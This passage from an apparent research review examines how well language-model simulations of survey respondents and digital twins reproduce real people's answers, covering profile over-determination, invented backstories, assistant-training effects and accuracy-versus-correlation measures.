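The last row estimates how many independent patterns it takes to describe someone's answers to all 15 questions. The estimate would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It is about five for the simulated respondents and nearly ten for the humans, so a few answers from a simulated respondent predict the rest better than a few from a real person would.

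The design guarantees part of this result. The prompt contained nothing about the person except the 31 attributes, and the researchers ran Gemini at the setting that removes almost all randomness, so its answers could depend on little besides the profile. Most of the variance that the regression left unexplained must therefore come from combinations of attributes that it missed. No model could have worked out from that prompt the part of the Polish woman's answers that was individual to her.

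The design did not determine how strongly the models would react to the profile, however, and their answers depended on it two to three times as strongly as human answers do. The design also allowed GPT-5-mini's answers to vary as much as those of people with the same profile, because the model ran with its normal randomness. The researchers tested this by asking it each question three times for 1,000 of the profiles. The variance between repeated answers was 0.098 in human units, only 12 percent of the variance that the profile leaves unexplained among humans. Repeating the question therefore reproduces neither the real woman's answers nor the spread of answers among women like her.

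### Typical answers at the wrong level

The simulated answers from both models are closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers are, as the abstract reports, but only after a correction that the abstract does not mention. Before the correction, the average squared distance from the typical answer is 0.808 for the humans, 0.829 for Gemini and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini, so Gemini's answers are slightly further away than the humans'. The correction subtracts each model's average error on each question, which lowers the distance to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini.

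Those errors are large, averaging 0.44 of a human standard deviation for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Both models' respondents were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and more in favor of redistribution than the people they stood for. They were also less religious and less likely to value obedience in children.

Interest in politics is the extreme case. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89 percent of the profiles, while 33 percent of the people chose it. A fifth of the people said they were not interested at all, compared with one in a thousand simulated respondents. Nearly every profile gets the same answer, so the answer reflects GPT-5-mini more than the profile. As a result, the profile accounts for less variation in the models' answers to this question than in people's.

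### Which attributes carry the answers

The researchers also estimated how much each attribute contributes to the predictable part. They added the attributes to the regression in many random orders and averaged the improvement from each one. Among humans, country accounts for 32 percent of the predictable part, circumstances for 31 percent and personal values for 37 percent. With Gemini, values account for 53 percent and country for 14 percent. With GPT-5-mini, values account for 70 percent and country for 9 percent.

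The models rely most on the value closest in meaning to the question. The table shows how much of the predictable part that value alone accounts for.

| Question | Value in the profile | Humans | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility to reduce climate change | Caring for nature | 25% | 54% | 62% |
| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment | 14% | 48% | 67% |
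| Children should learn obedience | Following rules | 10% | 39% | 67% |

Among humans, country is the best predictor of answers to all three questions, although a country's name has no obvious connection with obedience or income differences. Many people who follow rules themselves would not put obedience first when raising a child, but the models treat following rules and valuing obedience in children as nearly the same thing.

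The prompt's layout may have strengthened this effect. The list of values always came immediately before the question, and the researchers did not try another order.

A regression shows only that attributes and answers are correlated. To test whether GPT-5-mini's answers depend on these attributes, the researchers removed the three most important ones for each question from 1,000 profiles. For climate responsibility, these were caring for nature, helping others and understanding different people. One version of the prompt left out the three lines, and another kept them but replaced the values with "not recorded". The explained variance fell by about half either way, so the shorter prompt was not the cause. The other 28 attributes gained influence but made up only 14 to 19 percent of the loss. In an earlier run, the researchers removed only the top attribute, and the second-ranked attribute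 became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions.

The experiment is also a good test of whether the model picks a random person who fits the profile. If it did, the overall spread of answers would stay the same however many attributes the prompt listed, because the simulated population would be the same. A shorter profile would only leave more of that spread among people with the same profile. Instead, GPT-5-mini's answers became more alike when the three lines were missing. Their variance fell from 0.613 to 0.428 in human units, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent.

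The two immigration questions were exceptions. On both, the profile explained more variance after the removal than before, and openness to new experiences became the leading attribute.

### Why the match with the person stops at 0.28

Suchecki and Florès do not make the following calculation, but it needs only their averages. If a model's answer is related to a person's answer only through the predictable part, then:

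correlation(model, person) = correlation(model, predictable part) × correlation(predictable part, person)

For Gemini this gives 0.59 × 0.44, or about 0.26, and the observed correlation is 0.28. For GPT-5-mini it gives 0.55 × 0.44, or about 0.24, against an observed 0.26. So nearly all of the match with the individual comes from the part of the answer that the regression can predict from the profile. The small remainder probably reflects combinations of attributes that the regression misses, since the models had no other information about the person.

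A better model could raise the 0.59, which measures how closely the links between attributes and opinions in Gemini's answers match those in the human data. The 0.44 measures how strongly the profile is related to the person's answer, so it depends on what the profile includes. Even a model that reproduced the human links between these 31 attributes and opinions perfectly would reach only about 0.44. A regression that allows for combinations of attributes raises this limit to 0.46. Exceeding that would require a prompt with more information about the person.

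By the same figures, if another real person with the same profile answered in the Polish woman's place, their answers would be expected to correlate with hers at about 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19. Both models do better than that. So a weak match with the individual does not by itself show that a model answers in an inhuman way. The evidence for over-determination is instead the missing variation among people who share a profile.

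### What a country's name contributes

Wang used the same round of the survey to test which part of a profile affects the models' answers. The models were Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, both small and trained as assistants. The profiles contained up to 20 social and political facts written as sentences, but no statements of personal values.

With only gender, age and birth year in the prompt, Qwen's average answers for the 30 countries were almost uncorrelated with the real averages (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, and the full profile gave 0.44. When Wang put a false country into otherwise complete profiles, the answers matched the respondents' real country less well than when the profiles named no country. Wang concludes that the model applies a single expectation attached to the country's name and does not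 adjust it for the respondent's other details. The experiment can't show whether this expectation reflects knowledge of surveys or national stereotypes.

Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the people being simulated. No combination of model and prompt had a median correlation above 0.028, while a regression using five demographic facts reached 0.210. Some of this failure came from how Wang presented the answer scales. Most questions gave only a range of numbers, and Qwen often treated a low number as "less" when it meant "more". It ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, including whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Labeling the ends of the scale in words corrected most of the reversals that Wang retested. On the 22 questions in that test, it also raised the correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, still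 far below the regression's.

Wang then compared the model with estimates made without AI, which predicted a country's average answer from its neighbors' averages. Their typical error was under 6 percent of the length of the scale, compared with 18 percent for Qwen. The neighbor-based estimates were closer on 41 of the 42 questions. They also ranked the countries somewhat better than Qwen did when given the full profile, at 0.55 against 0.44. A researcher who already has survey data from the region would do better to use that data than to ask Qwen.

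Country matters most in Wang's results and little in those of Suchecki and Florès, but the two papers measured different things. Wang's 0.52 concerns country averages, while Suchecki and Florès divided up the variation among all 14,000 respondents, whose profiles also included values often close in meaning to the question.

The models differed more fundamentally in how they used personal details. When Wang ran the survey twice, 95 percent of the variation among Qwen's respondents within a country was random variation between runs. The profile determined hardly any of it, which is close to the opposite of over-determination. Wang's work is good evidence that a profile doesn't make the answer reflect the individual, but it doesn't support the claim that the profile controls the answer too tightly. That claim rests on the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

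### Whether noise in the human answers explains the gap

People do not always give the same answer when asked again, so the human figure of 0.192 may understate how strongly the profile determines what they really think.

The European Social Survey asked each person these questions only once, so Suchecki and Florès could not measure how much of the variation in answers is noise. Instead, they assumed a range of values for reliability, the share of the variation that reflects stable differences between people. If reliability is 0.70, the profile explains 0.192 ÷ 0.70, or 0.274, of the stable variation. The same correction for GPT-5-mini, based on its repeated answers, gives 0.880. On the typical question, human reliability would have to be as low as 0.222 to close the gap, which would mean that more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers is noise.

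The two-week retest by Park and colleagues provides an outside estimate. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.76. If the Europeans were equally consistent, the variance in their answers would divide roughly as follows:

- 0.19 predictable from the profile
- 0.57 stable, but not predictable from the profile
- 0.24 noise

This rough calculation applies an American figure to a European survey, but it suggests that most of what the models leave out is real and lasting disagreement between people with the same profile.

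### Lists, stories and newer models

Both European papers used profiles made up of attributes, so neither tests a life story directly. Someone who favors backstories could reply that a narrative adds the individual detail that these profiles lack.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that narrative form matters less than content. Simulations based on a short paragraph participants wrote about themselves predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, no better than simulations based on demographic attributes (59.7 against 60.4 percent correct). Turning the long interviews into bullet points, which removes the narrator's way of speaking, lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. However, these tests used people's own accounts and a model trained as an assistant, so they don't show how a base model would respond to an invented story.

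The kind of model may matter more. Suchecki and Florès tested only assistants, and they describe comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model as the natural next step. Kang and colleagues' partisan surveys give some reason to expect a difference, since GPT-4o's simulated Democrats varied too little and those of the base model Llama varied too much. Assistant training could therefore be part of the cause of over-determination, in which case the finding would apply less to the base models that Moon and colleagues prefer.

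Newer models might solve this problem, since Wang's are small and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are no longer recent. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 47 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a survey of Lithuanian employees about their work. The prompts contained eleven facts about a real employee, such as age, position and sector. The researchers scored how closely each simulated sample resembled the human one, and compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release did not score reliably higher than an earlier one in any line, and it scored reliably lower in five. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of the 47.

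That score is for whole samples, but the researchers also measured how well the profiles predict individuals' answers. They fitted a regression to 163 employees and used it to forecast the answers of 100 others. Its forecasts were only 1.0 percent better than giving every employee the same forecast, based on how often the 163 had chosen each answer. A regression fitted to so few people may miss weak patterns. Still, if age, position and sector barely predict how an employee feels about work, a more capable model would have little information to use.

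Park and colleagues found the same limit with Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations based on a person's demographic attributes agreed with that person on 61 percent of answers, but with a generic simulation, given no information about the person, on 75 percent. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73 percent) than with the generic simulation (64 percent).

This is the strongest reply to Suchecki and Florès, because it shows that a model can supply some of the individual part when the prompt contains evidence of it. It also limits their argument to profiles that cover far less than a long interview does. Their profiles gave each respondent's own ratings of 21 general values and ten other facts, which together explain less than a fifth of how people answer specific questions.

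Suchecki and Florès accept that the form of the information may matter as well as the amount, and they cite the interview results. But they warn that extra attributes may only give the model more material for building a typical answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) offers some support for this warning, as it found too little individuality even in twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions.

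## Whether invented detail adds human variety or the model's own assumptions

A census record might describe a 52-year-old white woman in Ohio. To turn the record into a life story, a model has to add details such as a job, a marital history, a religion or none, and weekend habits. Real women who fit the record differ on all of these, so a thousand invented stories could in principle restore the variety that a thousand copies of one profile lack. But the model invents every detail from its own assumptions about such women, and the record contains nothing to correct them.

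Small errors that lean the same way can add up as a model invents more details. Suppose half the people who fit a profile are Democrats and half are Republicans. Suppose also that each detail has two versions, one true of 60 percent of the Democrats and 40 percent of the Republicans, and the other the reverse, and that the details are unrelated to each other within each party. Both versions are then equally common among the real people. If a model instead writes the Democratic-leaning version 60 percent of the time, and a second model infers each narrator's party correctly from the details, the expected share of Democrats rises from 50 to 52 percent with one detail and to about 65 percent with ten. The share would stay at 50 percent with any number of details taken from the real people, or with invented details whose errors went in random directions and canceled out.

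### More invented detail, more Democratic votes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this by varying how much of a description a model had written. They used four kinds:

- a profile of age, sex, race and state, sampled from US Census Bureau data without a model
- the same profile with facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model chose from fixed categories
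- a longer profile to which the model also added subjective traits, such as politics and leisure, in its own words
- a free description that the model wrote from the sampled profile

The researchers sampled 1,000 profiles per state and asked six open models how the person in each profile would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The models included two sizes of Llama 3.1, and all six had some form of assistant training.

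When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and answered from them, the sampled profiles came closest to the real 2024 result. The simulated vote moved toward the Democrats as the model wrote more of the description, and with descriptions the model wrote freely, the Democratic candidate won every state. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 shifted in the same direction, although those results were presumably in the models' training data.

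Li, Chen and colleagues also had each model answer from descriptions that the other models had written, and the bias persisted. The answering model's own slant can't fully explain this, because the same models also answered from the sampled profiles. Much of the bias must have come from the descriptions.

The drift extended beyond elections. With more invented content, simulated respondents increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so the drift is not necessarily an error.

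The wording of the descriptions suggests a cause for the drift. They became more positive as the models wrote more of them. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the free descriptions, while words for hardship were absent. The direction of the drift can differ between models, however, since a seventh model, Yi-34B Chat, leaned substantially to the right.

Leaving party affiliation out of the sampled profiles probably made the election results more dramatic, because party predicts an American's vote better than almost anything else. If a model made too many of its characters Democrats, that error alone could produce much of the drift.

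### The case for open prompts and base models

Researchers who favor backstories can answer that Li, Chen and colleagues had their models write the stories in the wrong way. Moon and colleagues, like Kang and colleagues, give a base model an open-ended prompt and match the stories it writes to a population only afterward.

With an open request, researchers never ask the model to write as a woman in Ohio, so it can't write its idea of her. Matching then controls how many narrators of each kind enter the sample. A pool with too many Democrats does little harm if researchers select stories by party, as Moon and colleagues did for their political survey. But matching corrects only the traits researchers match on. If the conservative narrators in the pool are milder than real conservatives, selecting the right number of them doesn't correct the difference.

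Moon and colleagues say that assistant models give short, evasive and vague answers when asked for a backstory. They still used one, an instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, to write backstories matching given demographics, because base models sometimes ignored the demographics in the request. These backstories resemble Li, Chen and colleagues' free descriptions, except that the model was given each respondent's real traits, including party for the political survey. On that survey, the backstories did worse than a plain biography with both answering models, but with Mixtral answering, they did best of all on food and technology. Detail written by an assistant therefore seems to do the most harm on political questions, even when the party is right, though this rests on a single political survey.

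### What assistant training narrows

Moon and colleagues argue that assistant training narrows a model's range of voices. In their tests, the assistant versions of two models matched people's answers less closely than the base versions did with every kind of prompt, including backstories. The table shows how far the models' answers were from people's answers on the food survey.

| Prompt | Llama-3-70B, base | Llama-3-70B, assistant | Mixtral-8x22B, base | Mixtral-8x22B, assistant |
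|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile as short biography | 0.254 | 0.462 | 0.260 | 0.532 |
| Profile as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.422 | 0.347 | 0.567 |
| Backstory written to order | 0.244 | 0.461 | 0.236 | 0.464 |
| Free backstory, greedy match | 0.227 | 0.413 | 0.247 | 0.472 |

The free backstories also helped the assistants. Compared with the better profile, they reduced the distance by 0.009 for the Llama assistant and 0.060 for the Mixtral assistant, and by 0.011 and 0.013 for the corresponding base versions. Using a base model is not enough by itself, since the much smaller Llama-3-8B, also a base model, scored between 0.383 and 0.454, about as badly as the large Llama assistant.

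In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for the source of the narrowing in tasks without any person to imitate. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and asked it for one choice in each of 200 separate requests. It chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent.

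They then ran similar tasks on three small models and their base versions. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to produce the requested distribution. The error rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama to 0.34 in the assistant version, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training, the error grew at each stage after the base model, from 0.236 to 0.442. A version of Qwen with extra training on text other than instructions did slightly better than its base, so more training alone did not cause the increase.

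To test personas, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o demographic profiles and 100 questions from Pew surveys. In a smaller set of repeated trials, 57 percent of profile-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times. Combining the answers from 100 profiles gave an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o directly, without a profile, how Americans divide on the question.

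So assistant training can preserve a model's information about how opinion divides, but make the model give its most likely answer each time it speaks for one person. Jang and colleagues did not test life stories, but if the same thing happens when an assistant invents a life, a thousand requests for a plausible Ohio woman will return many versions of the most likely one. That would fit Li, Chen and colleagues' descriptions, which are cheerful and alike.

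*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, complicates the preference for base models. It scored 45 models on how well they predicted the answers of groups in 20 sets of human data. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than spreading the answers evenly over the options. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where opinion divides. Overall, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base version 13.3, although some smaller models did better without the tuning. The researchers had assistants state percentages for a whole group and read the base models' percentages from their internal probabilities. The scores therefore measure knowledge of groups, and an assistant could score well while still giving every simulated member of a group the same opinion.

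### Socially desirable answers

An assistant model can slant the results even when the profiles contain no invented detail. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three assistant models demographic profiles that included party and ideology, then had them answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. For nine questions, the researchers labeled one end of the answer scale as socially desirable. For example, on help with health insurance for people who can't afford it, they labeled increasing government spending as the desirable answer.

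Their desirability gap measures how much further the simulated answers lean toward that end than the human answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the gap may combine politeness with a political slant. Li, Chen and colleagues' election results are ambiguous in the same way.

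Including party and ideology in the profile did limit the slant. When Chapala and colleagues removed them, GPT-4.1-mini's divergence from the human answers roughly doubled, from 0.090 to 0.186. This is further reason to think that omitting party caused much of the error in the election simulations.

Of the prompt rewordings the researchers tried, the most reliable was to ask how "this respondent" would answer instead of putting the question to the model directly. This reduced the average size of the gap by about a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, but slightly increased it for Llama-3.1-70B. Assuring the model that nobody would judge its answers, a standard technique with human respondents, made GPT-4.1-mini's answers more socially desirable. A fuller rewording also had uneven effects in Europe, where only two of ten World Values Survey questions improved on both of the researchers'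 measures in all three countries tested.

The rewording that worked fits poorly with the argument for life stories, because it helped by having the model judge the respondent from outside, whereas a backstory is supposed to make the model answer as that person. For an assistant model, judging from outside may be more honest.

### Narrative and demographics with equal information

The fairest test of invented detail uses two prompts with the same facts about the respondent and adds a story to one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on twelve assistant models in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, using 30 findings from earlier research on online security and privacy. One prompt gave only age, sex, education and income. Another added a model-written character with a name, hobbies, personality and life experiences. Two more also described the character's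 approach to privacy, one in general and the other on the exact subject of the test.

Overall, the four kinds of prompt had almost the same average score, between 58.7 and 59.5 out of 100, but they differed on particular kinds of test. On attitude questionnaires, general life details raised the score from about 66 to 71, while details on the exact subject lowered it to 54.

The extra detail removed variety from the answers to one question, which asked whether people shred or burn personal documents when disposing of them. With the general description of privacy habits, 461 of 759 simulated respondents chose the highest answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With the description tailored to the subject, the model wrote privacy-conscious characters and then answered as they would, so 754 chose the highest answer and only one mentioned lacking the equipment.

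*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a better result for invented stories. The model first wrote 400 stories in reply to "Tell me about yourself." The researchers matched them to respondents on six attributes and put only the story in the survey prompt. They compared this with a prompt that gave a profile in sentences, in the style of the early GPT-3 experiment. On a distance measure that takes party into account, the stories came closer to the human answers in all four comparisons. With a Qwen model, the stories scored 0.112 against 0.295 for the profiles in one comparison and 0.348 against 0.824 in the other. With Google's Gemma 4, the scores were 0.413 against 0.721 and 0.431 against 0.741. A statistical sampler that used no language model scored about 0.365, so it was closer to the human answers than the stories were with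 Gemma, but less close than they were with Qwen.

The two results may differ because the models wrote the stories differently. In Li, Li and colleagues' test, the models wrote each character from a list of attributes, which helped little. In the other test, the model wrote freely and the researchers matched the stories afterward, which helped more. The backstory researchers would predict this difference, but the tests also used different models and subjects, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

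### Starting from real people's posts

Another way to limit a model's assumptions is to give it real material and then correct the mix of characters that results. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) first checked existing collections of invented characters. They had Qwen2.5-72B complete a personality questionnaire as each character and compared the results with those of a million people. Every collection brought the model's results closer to the human ones than using no character did, but clear differences remained.

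The researchers then built their own collection from blogs, Reddit and Twitter. A model summarized each author's posts in at most 100 words, which produced more than 160,000 short descriptions. To correct the mixture, they had a model answer the personality questionnaire from each description and calculated a weight:

weight = how common these answers are among humans ÷ how common they are among the descriptions

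If a pattern of answers is twice as common among humans as among the descriptions, each description that produces it gets a weight of 2. The researchers kept the 70 percent of descriptions with the highest weights, then sampled from those, favoring the ones whose answers were closest to the human answers. The resulting collection matched human answers on personality better than existing collections did, and it also did better on other questionnaires.

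This method corrects for traits that demographic matching misses, such as how anxious or outgoing people are. But the weights depend on the answers a model gives from a description, so a description can get a high weight because the model misread it in a way that happened to help. The earlier filtering may also have removed some of the unpleasant opinions that real people hold, because an assistant model discarded posts it rated harmful or low quality.

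Real people wrote the posts, but nobody asked them the survey questions. *Synthia* (2025), which also builds its characters from social media, compares those characters with Pew respondents of similar demographics. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) infers characters from records of behavior and scores them against the answers of demographic groups. The real material in these methods can make the variety more human, but the tests still compare groups rather than individuals.

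### The same people with three different prompts

A decisive experiment would interview real people about their lives and have them complete a survey twice, two weeks apart. A model would then answer the survey for each person from three prompts: the person's attributes alone, the attributes with a matching invented life story, and the attributes with the person's own story. The invented and real stories would need to be the same length, and researchers should test both the base and assistant versions of the same model.

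If an invented life is enough to make a model answer like a real person, answers based on invented stories should match the spread of human answers, and the links between them, about as well as answers based on real stories do. If the invented stories mainly reflect the model's assumptions, the average answers should shift away from the human averages in a consistent direction, as the simulated votes did.

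Testing how well each prompt predicts individuals' answers would distinguish the prompts more clearly. An invented story might help the model use the respondent's attributes better, but any further variety it adds is unrelated to the person. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 between Gemini's answers and those of the matched people. If invented stories doubled the variance of such answers by adding differences unrelated to those people, the correlation would fall to 0.28 ÷ √2, or about 0.20. The sample would look more human, but each simulated respondent would resemble its counterpart less. Only the person's own story could both make the sample look more human and improve the match between each simulated respondent and its counterpart.

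Moon and colleagues have run the part of this experiment that uses invented stories, and Park and colleagues have run the part that uses people's own accounts. Their results can't simply be combined, because the people, questions and models differed.

Adding a fourth prompt, the real story of a stranger with the same attributes, would make the result easier to interpret. Suppose this story matched the spread of human answers as well as the person's own story did, but predicted the individual's answers no better than an invented one. The improvement in spread would then come from using a real person's story, while the improvement in individual prediction would depend on the story being the person's own. The researchers would also have to remove any opinions on the survey's topics from the interviews, since the person's own story might otherwise do better only because it already contained the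 answers.

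## Why digital twins can score high on accuracy and low on correlation

In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from long questionnaires. The twins' answers were about 72 percent accurate, which is 88 percent of the accuracy people reached when they answered the same questions again. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put new questions to the same people and their twins and found an average individual-level correlation of only 0.20, which is compatible with the earlier result.

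If 60 percent of people choose the same option, a modal-answer baseline, which predicts that option for everyone, is 60 percent accurate. It can score even higher on a rating scale if near misses earn partial credit. Suppose 40 percent of people choose the midpoint of a five-point scale, 20 percent choose each neighboring point and 10 percent choose each end. Predicting the midpoint for everyone misses by 0.8 points on average. The ends of the scale are four points apart, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.8/4, or 0.80. Picking answers at random would score 0.64. But the midpoint prediction is the same for everyone, so researchers count its correlation with people's actual answers as zero.

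### How Twin-2K-500 reaches 72 percent

The 72 percent comes from Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 American adults' answers to four rounds of surveys in early 2025. The surveys took almost two and a half hours in total. The first three rounds covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They also included 16 classic experiments on judgment and a study of whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. The fourth repeated the experiments and the price study after a two-week break.

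Toubia and colleagues left the 88 repeated questions out of the prompt, gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers as text, and had it answer the 88 as that person. A yes-or-no answer scored 1 if it matched the person's and 0 if it didn't. For other questions, the score was:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

The accuracy scores are averages, taken within each of the 17 tasks and then across tasks. The twins scored 71.72 percent, people who answered the questions again scored 81.72 percent against their own earlier answers, and random guessing scored 59.17 percent.

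Random guessing has a normalized accuracy of 72 percent on these tasks, which makes the twins' 88 percent much less impressive. The twins closed 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and people's accuracy when repeating their own answers. Even that figure overstates how well the twins capture individuals, because random guessing doesn't take into account which answers are common.

Changing the method made little difference. Other prompt layouts and models scored between 67.9 and 71.9 percent. In an earlier version of *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1-mini scored 69.6 percent after further training on 500 samples.

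The average also hides some large errors. About 45 percent of participants supported deporting more people who were in the country illegally, compared with 26 percent of the twins. When asked about a vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death, against a flu that carried a 10 percent risk, about 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, calculated correlations for the same twins on 12 comparisons from the experiments, in which participants had randomly received one of two versions of a question. They first subtracted the average answer to each version, so that reacting to the wording as people generally do would not raise a twin's correlation. The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 were below 0.10.

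One of these experiments tests whether people take more risks when a choice mentions losses instead of gains. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who was unusually willing to take the risk. Chance strongly affects anyone's answer to a single puzzle, which limits how high such correlations can go, but a twin with no information about the person would also score close to zero.

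### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Classic experiments are also a poor test because a model may have read about them in training. Peng and colleagues therefore designed 19 studies, many with new material, on subjects such as luxury goods, privacy, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. They registered 164 outcomes and their basic performance measures in advance. Of the original participants, 1,784 took part in at least one study. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of one participant's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters.

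For comparison, the researchers ran the same questions with only the 14 demographic answers in the prompt, and again with nothing about the person.

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Average individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

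Giving the twins hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and preferences raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It also raised the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

A prompt with no information about the person still produced a correlation of 0.080, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version. The same effect probably accounts for some of the full twins' correlation of 0.197, which would then overstate how much the twins capture about individuals.

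Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given their full data predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the accuracy is 0.833 in both cases, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. In the actual results for this question, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

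Correlations were lower than average for political outcomes and for questions with a socially desirable answer. Many questions about values are political or have a socially desirable answer, so their correlations may be below 0.197.

The choice of model doesn't explain the low correlation. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on Twin-2K-500. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

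### How the twins distort people's answers

One of the five distortions Peng and colleagues describe is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was closer to the answer the model gave with no personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to the answer of the person it represented (0.252 away).

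They call another stereotyping, because the full twin's answer was closer still (0.132) to the answer the model gave from demographics alone. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the twins, since chance affects people's answers more than a model's. In the fourth round of Twin-2K-500, people's answers differed from their own earlier ones by about 0.18 of the scale, so even an excellent twin's answers would differ somewhat from its person's.

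The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern the researchers call representation bias. A twin that stays near the middle of the scale will be closer to moderates, so the lack of variation may partly explain this pattern. It explains the differences by income and education less well.

The remaining distortions are in the content of the twins' answers, where Peng and colleagues found ideological biases. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They were also too rational and too well informed, tending to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer.

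Digital twins' results on familiar experiments can be misleading. People tend to keep whatever option they are given at the start, which is called the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known published scenario but not in a new one. They may have been reproducing the published finding rather than acting on the tendency behind it.

### How much the questionnaires could have predicted

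Peng and colleagues then tested whether the low correlations came from the model or from the data in its prompt. They trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to predict 106 of the outcomes from the same personal data. Unlike a twin, XGBoost has to learn from other people's answers to the new question. With 650 such answers, its average correlation was still below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 answers and the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75.

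This is a respectable result for a model that has seen no answers to the question. It also suggests that much of what people said in the new studies could not be predicted from their earlier answers, at least by this method. Suchecki and Florès reached a similar limit with 31 attributes, and conditioning on answers to more than 500 questions did not remove it.

Richer data can still improve a simulation in ways that the accuracy score doesn't measure. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated older Europeans from either seven demographic facts or about 175 of each person's survey answers. With demographics alone, answers to subjective questions clustered around the average, and the simulated respondents gave too few wrong or "don't know" answers to questions on financial knowledge. Prompts with the survey answers reduced both problems but didn't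 eliminate them.

The researchers also repeated an American study of retirement saving with simulated Americans. The original study had found that a person's attitude to risk, attention to the future and financial knowledge affect saving both separately and in combination. Only the simulations with fuller data showed combined effects, and some of these differed in size or direction from those found in people.

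### Correlation between people and correlation within one person

Some papers report much higher correlations for digital twins because they calculate a different kind of correlation. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds. The individual-level correlation compares different people on one question. A profile correlation compares the highs and lows of one person's answers across many questions with those of their twin.

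Suppose Ana and Ben rate three statements from 1 to 5, and a model gives both of their twins the same answers:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Twin of Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Twin of Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 |

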